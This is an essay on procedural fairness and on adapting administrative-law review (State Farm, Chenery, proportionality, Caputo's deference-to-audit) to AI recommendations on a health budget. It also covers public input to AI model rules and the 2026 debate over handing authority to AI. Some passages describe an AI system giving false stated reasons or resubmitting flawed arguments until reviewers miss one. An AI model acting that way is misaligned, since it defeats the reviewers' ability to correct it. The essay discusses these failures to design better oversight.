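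Interviews can't establish that fair treatment causes acceptance, since people who already trust the police may also describe them as fair. Experiments have produced mixed results. In a trial in Scotland, officers who stopped drivers followed guidance meant to make the encounters fairer, and drivers' satisfaction fell relative to the comparison group. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) ran many experiments on public decisions and found that fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but that getting the outcome they wanted mattered far more.

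Evidence also suggests that people can feel fairly treated without having any influence. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) had 179 students work towards a goal that an experimenter set. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards, too late to affect the goal, still thought it fairer than those who never spoke.

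An authority can therefore test the fairness of its procedure better by checking whether objections can change decisions than by asking patients whether they are satisfied. Satisfaction isn't a valid test because an AI system could listen patiently and courteously to everyone, at almost no cost, and pass nothing on to the board. To check whether objections matter, the authority could plant errors in old decisions, as it might to test a debate, and count how many an appeal panel corrects. If the panel upheld every decision, including those with planted errors, its hearings would give patients no real chance to change a decision.

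### Public input to the rules for AI models

AI companies have tried to give the public a say in the general rules their models follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution, the list of principles that Anthropic used in training. Participants contributed 1,127 short statements on an online platform called Polis and cast 38,252 votes on one another's. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own.

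The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The one trained on the public's version showed less bias across nine social categories. Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

That principle would help screen out option D. But the exercise was less helpful for choosing between A and B, because the researchers chose statements that different groups of voters agreed on. The statements they left out for lack of consensus included one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

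OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study that started from examples instead of principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts where people might disagree about how a model should behave. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses and explained their ranking. A model then ranked the same responses according to OpenAI's published specification, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about the limits of acceptable speech, such as political and sexual content.

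OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the specification. A researcher wrote the proposals in one version of the process, and a model wrote and tested them in another. Staff then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with one another. It also depends on how the ranking model interpreted an ambiguous document. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged responses in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and that nobody asked them afterward whether the proposed changes matched what they meant. The study therefore collected opinions about how a model should behave, but not about how much weight each value should get.

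Companies haven't made such exercises a fixed part of how they write rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in public feedback, partly to help people keep control of how AI behaves. Anthropic's own staff wrote most of the constitution it published in January 2026, and they sought comments from outside experts.

### AI as a mediator

Surveys collect opinions that people already hold, whereas deliberation gives them a chance to change their minds. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could help in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). Across their experiments, 5,734 people in Britain discussed political and social questions in small groups, though only through written exchanges with the AI mediator. It worked as follows:

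1. Each participant wrote down an opinion.
2. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might endorse.
3. A second model predicted how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predictions to choose one.
4. Participants criticised the chosen statement.
5. The system used the criticisms to write a revised version.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. Group members also tended to agree more after the process than before. An online citizens' assembly that reflected the makeup of the British population produced similar results.

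The result is encouraging evidence that AI can summarise the views of a divided group. It is weaker evidence that the groups reached better conclusions, since the system didn't check participants' facts, and people can converge on a mistake. A statement that everyone endorses may also be vague. The members of a board split between A and B might all endorse "the budget should save as many lives as possible while protecting the worst off", and then split again when they vote.

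Some later projects have been larger. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed about 4,000 ideas for the area's future and voted on them more than a million times. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used AI to group and summarise the results. No official could have read all the material with the same care, but officials who rely on the summary let the AI choose what they see. They can at least check the summary against a random sample of the original ideas.

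### Can a fair process replace a right answer?

A citizens' panel might hear from every side, follow its rules exactly and vote unanimously for D. Defenders of fair procedures can reply that a vote has authority only over permissible options, and that the reasons for excluding disabled people would fail Daniels and Sabin's second condition. This is a good reply when nearly everyone recognises the wrong, but it is less helpful when people disagree about whether an option is unjust, because someone then has to decide what the panel may vote on.

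A panel may also leave out the people a decision affects most. Suppose 2% of the population belongs to the worst-off group. A random panel of 30 has a 55% chance of including none of them, since 0.98³⁰ is about 0.55. Even a random sample of 1,000 would include only about 20, who would lose any vote in which the others put their own interests first. Organisers can recruit extra members from the group or make sure its representatives speak before the vote, but they still have to decide how many votes the group should have, and that choice can determine whether A or B wins. About a third of the participants in OpenAI's study lived in the United States, and all of them had to be able to read English, so the study provides little evidence about the values of people who speak no English.

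Another difficulty is that people can agree to a rule without agreeing with every application of it. Patients might all support "give extra weight to the worst off" but disagree about whether the weight should be 1.2 or 1.7, or about who counts as worst off. An authority could settle many more cases by asking the public for the weight and a definition of the group as well as the principle. It also needs an appeal process for cases nobody foresaw, such as repairs to damp housing. Inferring rules from people's judgments about cases, as OpenAI did, has the opposite weakness, because people who agree that one response is better than another may have different rules in mind.

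Companies also control what they ask the public. OpenAI chose the prompts in advance, and it says it was less likely to adopt changes to rules that ranked higher in its specification's order of priority. Participants could influence how a model discusses politics but couldn't propose that the company not release it. In the company's defence, its staff know about risks that participants never saw, such as the use of a permissive rule for mass manipulation, and it is legally responsible for its products. Somebody has to choose the questions in any consultation, but the company could let an outside body do so. It could also commit to answering every proposal in public, much as American agencies must consider comments on the rules they propose. Without some such commitment, these exercises don't meet Daniels and Sabin's fourth condition.

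### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever give AI authority over important decisions. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems (ones far more capable than people). She also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but in many cases will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

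Supporters of handing decisions over to AI argue that if it can demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so would lead to deaths. They compare this with self-driving cars, which they think should replace human drivers once statistics show that the cars are safer. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an essay in which the writer Scott Alexander goes further. Alexander would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction for humanity, if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned with human values.

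Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI system was so benevolent, and what role the consent of most of humanity would play. The objection about consent would remain even if someone could establish the system's benevolence. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, also rejected a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes Ball on why so many people in the industry expect a handover anyway. He thinks they share an intuition that it is inevitable, whether or not they consider it good.

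Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy that greater efficiency doesn't justify giving up self-determination (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by its report.

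Amodei also distinguished governing from completing a task. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views about letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) describes his complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

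Observers disagree about how much weight to give Amodei's denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements, but argues that none of the companies has a workable alternative to a handover if it builds superintelligence. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

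The leaders' public positions on authority are close. They differ more over which decisions count as tasks, and a health budget can look like either a task or an act of government. Working out which package scores highest for a given k is a task, while choosing k for a whole population is closer to governing. An authority could delegate the scoring and choose k itself, though it would have to check for weights hidden in the system's descriptions and definitions.

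The comparison with self-driving cars also works only for the factual part of the budget, because nothing like crash statistics could show that an AI system chooses k better than people do. The argument from competence is therefore weakest for the decisions where authority matters most.

Supporters of delegation can answer that human boards can't prove they choose k well either, and that legislatures already let unelected bodies such as NICE set value weights. They can add that a public could authorise an AI system in the same way. But Parliament can still replace NICE's leaders or change its rules, and patient groups can appeal. *All Watched Over* (2026) similarly attributes the United States' success to checks and balances, not to the wisdom of its presidents. A public that handed over authority permanently would give up its power to correct decisions, including the decision to hand over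 authority.

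## How courts review decisions they do not remake

People who delegate decisions to experts can keep some power to correct those decisions by allowing challenges in court. Suppose a patients' group sues the health authority over its decision to fund package A. The judge knows much less about medicine than the authority's staff and has no mandate to set a health budget, so will usually ask whether the authority acted lawfully and for sensible reasons, and leave the choice of package to the authority.

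Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that government agencies know more about their subjects than the legislatures that create them and the courts that review them, and may also drift from their original purpose. An overseer of AI is in a similar position to those legislatures and courts. Judges cannot easily make up for their lack of knowledge. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, quotes Justice John Paul Stevens as saying, during the US Supreme Court's deliberations on a technical pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

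### From a fresh decision to strong deference

A *standard of review* is the legal test that determines how closely a court examines another body's decision. *Rule by Reasonableness* (Zaring, 2011) counts at least six in US administrative law. The table lists the main ones, roughly from least to most deferential.

| Standard | What it applies to | What the court asks |
|---|---|---|
| De novo | Constitutional questions and, since 2024, most questions of law | What is the right answer? |
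| *Skidmore* | An agency's reading of a statute | How persuasive is the agency's reasoning? |
| Substantial evidence | Facts found in formal hearings | Could a reasonable person reach this finding from the record? |
| Arbitrary and capricious | Policy choices and many findings of fact | Did the agency consider what mattered and explain itself rationally? |
| *Chevron* (1984 to 2024) | An agency's reading of an ambiguous statute | Is this reading permissible, even if the court prefers another? |

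In de novo review, the judge works out the answer afresh, so the parties get a second opinion. Review under the other standards is meant to take less work and expertise than making the decision. The arbitrary-and-capricious standard matters most for moral tradeoffs because it applies to choices the law leaves to an agency's discretion.

### The seat-belt case

The leading decision on that standard is *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983), with Justice Byron White writing for the Supreme Court. In 1977 the US Department of Transportation had ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts, which protect people without any action on their part. Its safety agency estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and expected 60% of new cars to have airbags. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and drivers could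 permanently detach most of these belts. The agency withdrew the rule after concluding that it might save few lives for its cost of about $1 billion, and insurance companies sued.

All nine justices agreed that the agency had acted arbitrarily in one respect. If detachable belts were the problem, it could have required airbags, but its statement didn't contain one sentence about that option. White listed four grounds on which a court would normally find a decision arbitrary:

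1. The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
2. It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
3. Its explanation runs counter to the evidence before it.
4. Its explanation is so implausible that neither a difference in view nor expertise could account for it.

In court, the carmakers' lawyers offered several reasons against requiring airbags, such as the difficulty of fitting them in small cars. White refused to consider these reasons because the agency had not given them when it made its decision.

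Under the *Chenery* rule, a U.S. court must judge an agency's decision solely by the grounds the agency invoked. The rule comes from two Supreme Court cases about the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The SEC first justified its order by principles it believed earlier courts had established, and in 1943 the Court found that those principles didn't support it. The SEC then reached the same result by relying on its own experience and the purposes of the statute, and in 1947 the Court upheld the order. It explained that a court that supplied better grounds would be making a decision that Congress had given to the agency. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* notes that judges are more lenient with Congress and with lower courts, whose decisions they may uphold for reasons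 nobody gave at the time.

### Britain and Canada

British courts traditionally intervene only if a decision is so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. This test comes from a 1947 case in which the town of Wednesbury let a cinema open on Sundays only if it kept out children under 15. The Court of Appeal upheld the condition without deciding whether it was wise. In 1995, Cambridge's health authority refused to pay for further treatment for a ten-year-old girl with leukaemia, and a lower court told it to reconsider. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling the same day, saying that judges could not decide how best to allocate a limited budget among patients.

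When a decision restricts a human right, British courts apply a stricter test, *proportionality*. Suppose package A saved money by closing the only clinic for deaf patients, and the court accepted that this affected their rights. It would ask four questions:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify restricting a right?
2. Does closing the clinic actually serve that aim?
3. Could the authority achieve the aim in a less harmful way?
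4. Does the closure strike a fair balance between the patients' rights and everyone else's interests?

Evidence can largely settle the second and third questions. To answer the fourth, the judge must weigh one group's loss against the gain to others, as the authority already had to do.

The choice between these tests can affect the outcome. In 1995 the Court of Appeal upheld Britain's ban on gay people in the armed forces because it was not irrational. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that enforcing the ban had violated the right to private life. It criticised the British test because the threshold for irrationality was so high that courts could not consider whether the interference with that right was proportionate.

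Canada's Supreme Court set out its current approach in *Vavilov* (2019), a case about an official's decision to cancel the citizenship certificate of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. Judges normally review a decision for reasonableness, starting from the decision-maker's written reasons. They check whether the reasoning is incoherent and whether the facts and the law can't support the decision. They also expect the decision-maker to answer the main arguments people raised, and to explain more when the consequences for someone are severe.

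The first kind of flaw can be easy to find. Suppose the AI system's stated weight for the worst off is k = 1, but it recommends A even though B scores higher at that weight. A judge could reject the recommendation as incoherent without having an opinion about what k should be.

### The four grounds applied to a budget recommendation

Suppose the authority's rules require the AI system to consider total life-years and the needs of the worst off, and the system recommends A. The system's argument for A could be arbitrary on any of the *State Farm* grounds.

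| Ground | Example of a fault | How a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Improper factor | It gives A credit for the taxes that recovered patients will pay | Compare the reasons with the authority's rules |
| Missing aspect | It rejects B because one of B's drugs is scarce, without considering a substitute | Look for any mention of a substitute |
| Contrary to the evidence | It says A's main drug helps patients over 70, but the trial found that it didn't | Read the trial |
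| Implausible | It says that 300 fewer life-years would make no difference to the worst off | Ask whether any sensible official could believe this |

A reviewer could find all of these faults without choosing between A and B. Unlike with a rubric score, a single serious fault is enough to send the recommendation back. But an equally careful case for B would also pass, as it would with a rubric, so the four grounds can only screen recommendations.

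In harder cases, the reviewer still has to judge the merits. If the rules said only "spend the budget fairly", deciding whether taxes are an improper factor would be a moral judgment. The second ground also requires judgment, because every recommendation leaves something out and the reviewer has to decide which omissions are important. White avoided much of this difficulty because the agency's own rule already recognised airbags as a solution. A reviewer could similarly insist that the AI system discuss every option and consideration that the authority has already recognised, though this won't help with a consideration that nobody has thought of.

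The third ground requires the least moral judgment, although if two good trials conflict, the reviewer may have to defer to whoever understands them better. The fourth is the most open to abuse. Almost any reviewer would reject a k of −1, which would give life-years for the worst off no value, while a k of 0.3 looks like an ordinary difference in view. Between those values, a reviewer who strongly favours the worst off may start to call other people's weights implausible.

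The court was unanimous about the airbags, where the agency had given no reason, but split five to four about the belts, where the justices disagreed over whether its reason was sufficient. The agency had said that it couldn't reliably predict that detachable belts would raise seat-belt use by even five percentage points. White replied that the agency had ignored the possibility that people who buckle up only sometimes might leave an automatic belt attached out of inertia. The four dissenters thought the agency's explanation was adequate. They also argued that an agency may reasonably reassess a rule's costs and benefits after voters elect a new president (Pierce, 2026). One case can't establish a general pattern, but this split is what one would expect if people find it easier to agree that a reason is absent than that it is insufficient.

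### Do the standards change results?

Zaring pooled 11 studies with 5,081 observations and found that courts upheld agencies 69% of the time, with little variation between standards of review. In his own study of 226 cases, as described by Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, courts upheld agencies about 70% of the time under both the substantial-evidence and arbitrary-and-capricious tests. If the standards work as intended, agencies should win more often under the deferential ones. Zaring concludes that judges apply a single test of reasonableness, whichever standard they cite.

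Barnett and Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* found a similar overall rate. It examined 1,558 agency interpretations of statutes that appeals courts reviewed from 2003 to 2013, of which the courts upheld 71%. The rate varied widely with the standard of review. According to the Federalist Society's *Chevron Deference in the Circuit Courts*, a draft of the study put it at 77.3% when judges applied *Chevron*, 56.0% under *Skidmore* and 38.5% when judges decided afresh. This doesn't prove that the standard made the difference, because judges had some freedom to choose which standard applied, and a judge who already agreed with an agency may have been readier to apply *Chevron*.

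Similar success rates under strict and lenient standards don't prove that the standard has no effect, because agencies may change their decisions in response to it. Suppose a court upholds 70 of every 100 decisions under a strict standard. If it switches to a lenient one, the agency may start taking bolder decisions and still win only 70 times in 100. Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, raises this problem and tries to put limits on how much it could matter. He used language models to analyse about 500,000 published federal cases going back to 1875, and found no consistent link between how deferential the law was and how often agencies won. Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, found that appeals courts upheld about 71% of agency decisions in 1984 and 81% in 1985, the year after *Chevron*, but part of the increase had disappeared by 1988.

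Stiglitz suggests that workload may matter more than doctrine, because judges lack the time to decide most cases afresh and tend to defer regardless of the standard of review. When they care about a case, they can usually interpret the standard to allow the result they want. If he is right, giving the reviewers of an AI system more time may help more than rewording their instructions.

Judges' politics also affect the results. Miles and Sunstein (2008), in *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, studied challenges to decisions about the environment and labour relations. Democratic appointees were more likely to find conservative decisions arbitrary, and Republican appointees were more likely to find liberal ones arbitrary. The differences were largest when presidents of the same party had appointed all three judges on a panel. Miles and Sunstein say that politics doesn't dominate judges'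 votes, but they seriously doubt that this kind of review is a neutral safeguard and suggest making it less demanding. Strauss, a law professor at Columbia, replied that they may have mistaken where an unavoidable problem appears for what causes it, and that the existing framework is more reasonable than they suggest.

A health authority could run the same test on its own reviewers, checking whether those who personally favour B find more faults in cases for A, and vice versa. If so, it could put both kinds of reviewer on each panel.

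### What agencies do afterwards

A court that finds a decision arbitrary usually sends it back to the agency (a *remand*). The agency may then change its decision or find better reasons for it. After the seat-belt case, according to a Department of Justice brief, the government adopted a new rule that phased in airbags or automatic belts from September 1986. The SEC, by contrast, reached the same result twice. Schuck and Elliott found that after remands, the people who had sued won major changes in about 40% of cases.

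That figure suggests that having to explain a decision again can change the decision as well as the written reasons for it. It doesn't show that the new decisions were better, and some agencies may have given way because the political climate had changed or because they wanted to avoid more litigation.

### American law since 2024

In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now use their own judgment about what a statute means, though they may still give weight to an agency's view. The change concerns questions of law, so agencies' policy choices remain subject to the *State Farm* test. Bolinder (2026) argues that judges must first decide afresh whether Congress gave the agency the power it used, and only then ask, under *State Farm*, whether the agency used that power arbitrarily. Reviewers of AI advice could adopt the same order. If nobody had authorised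 the AI system to recommend closing hospitals, reviewers could reject that recommendation without assessing the reasons for it.

The Court has become more deferential in other areas. In *Seven County* (2025), a lower court had faulted a federal agency for not studying the oil drilling and refining that a planned railway in Utah might encourage. The Supreme Court held that judges should defer substantially to an agency's choices about how far an environmental study needs to go. This makes it harder to win by arguing that an agency overlooked something, at least in environmental cases.

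In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Court overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo thinks this decision and *Loper Bright* both move power to institutions that the Court considers easier to understand and hold responsible. If presidents now change agencies' policies more often, agencies will have to explain more changes. In *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Pierce urges the Court to keep the demanding version of that duty.

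### Proposals for AI

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to Caputo. Legal scholars have proposed several ways to make such uses easier to review.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, draw on English administrative law, which treats a decision as a process that starts well before anyone decides. They argue that the fault often lies outside a model's internal workings, which much research tries to explain. For example, an organisation may use a model for an unsuitable purpose. They therefore want organisations to keep records at every stage, from commissioning a system and choosing its training data to making individual decisions and investigating complaints, but they warn that too much information can hide what matters. In the budget case, useful records would show who defined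 the worst-off group, what the officials asked the system, and whether they changed its answer.

Caputo's 2025 paper discusses limits on what people delegate. Congress may give an agency power only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide its use, and must be especially clear when it delegates major questions. By analogy, "recommend a good budget" would be too vague an instruction for an AI system. "Maximise life-years, give the worst off a k of 0.8 and exclude nobody because of disability" would give reviewers something to check the recommendation against. The paper suggests that people might keep some decisions, such as those about autonomous AI in the military, for themselves.

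The 2026 paper proposes what Caputo calls *deference to audit*. Judges can't evaluate a complex model, but they can find out whether competent people have tested it. An agency would compile a dossier on each important AI system, covering:

- what the system does and how much say people have over its output
- where its data came from
- how well it performs, including for different groups of people
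- how testers tried to make it fail
- how the agency monitors it and what has changed since it was introduced
- who is responsible for it, and what its supplier keeps secret

If independent auditors confirmed that the agency met the required standards, judges would presume the technical parts of its decision were reasonable. Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the auditors missed.

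An agency would also have to announce and explain any model update that significantly changed the results, the reasons behind them or who was affected. Suppose the health authority reruns 50 old budgets after an update and finds that 12 recommendations have switched from A-like packages to B-like ones, although the life-year estimates are the same. The new model apparently gives the worst off more weight. Reviewers can detect this without deciding which weight is better, and the authority can then decide whether it wanted the change.

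An audit can't show whether the weight k was right to begin with, because auditors have no outcomes to compare it with. Caputo describes a related danger he calls "value laundering", in which officials pass off a political choice as a technical result. He would require agencies to state such choices and explain how they made them, so that the public could see k and dispute it.

Caputo says his plan will fail if the work of auditing grows as fast as the complexity of the systems. He expects it to grow more slowly, partly because checking an answer generally takes less work than producing one. That difference is plausible for forecasts, calculations and records, but it may not hold for weighing moral tradeoffs.

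### How far the comparison holds

Courts look closely at an agency's reasons partly because the agency has to work to produce them. An AI system can write a new case for A in seconds each time a reviewer rejects one. Suppose a reviewer misses a faulty argument 20% of the time, and the system submits ten faulty arguments. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one faulty argument gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The authority could reduce the risk by limiting attempts and showing reviewers the rejected versions.

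An AI system's stated reasons may also differ from those that produced its recommendation. The *Chenery* rule doesn't solve this problem, because a system can give a false reason at the time of the decision as easily as afterwards. Courts face the same difficulty with officials. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the government from adding a citizenship question to the census because the official reason, enforcing voting rights, appeared contrived. *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court* treats the Court's rules on such pretexts as part of a wider effort to make officials answer to the public for their real reasons. Judges in the census case could compare the stated reason with internal records of how officials reached the decision, but an AI system may leave no comparable records.

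Caputo replies that people are often wrong about their own reasons too, and that reviewers can test an AI system in ways they can't test an official. If the system's explanation for rejecting B is that a drug is scarce, reviewers can run it again with the drug plentiful. If it still recommends A, the shortage probably wasn't decisive. He also hopes researchers will learn to read a model's reasons from its internal workings, though he calls this speculative.

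Another objection is that legal procedure is slow. Caputo gives the example of the US air-quality standard for fine particles, where changing one number took three years and involved processing 700,000 public comments and writing an explanation of about 200 pages. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, worry that such procedures may be too burdensome for regulating a technology that changes as fast as AI. But most of this delay comes from making rules and preparing for lawsuits, not from asking the four *State Farm* questions. A reviewer could ask those questions about a budget recommendation in an afternoon, and an AI judge could do a first pass in minutes.

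Courts also have a statute to compare a decision with, but many people who consult an AI system have nothing like it. The daughter deciding whether to leave her job has not written down which factors count. A reviewer could reject advice that ignored her father's illness or contradicted anything else she told the system. But if she never mentioned her own health, the reviewer would have to judge whether it was important enough to raise.

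A court's authority may be the hardest thing to reproduce. Federal judges in the United States don't work for the agencies they review, the president can't dismiss them, and they can set a decision aside. An employee who reviews AI recommendations for the company that built the system may have none of this independence or power, and a manager can overrule an inconvenient finding even if the reviewer applied the four grounds perfectly. Caputo proposes combining auditors inside each agency with outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, and letting courts enforce the standards. Private companies would need a law or a binding contract to give outside reviewers similar power. Until reviewers have that power, their approval shows that someone looked at the reasons, but the company could still have followed a bad recommendation over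 their objections.
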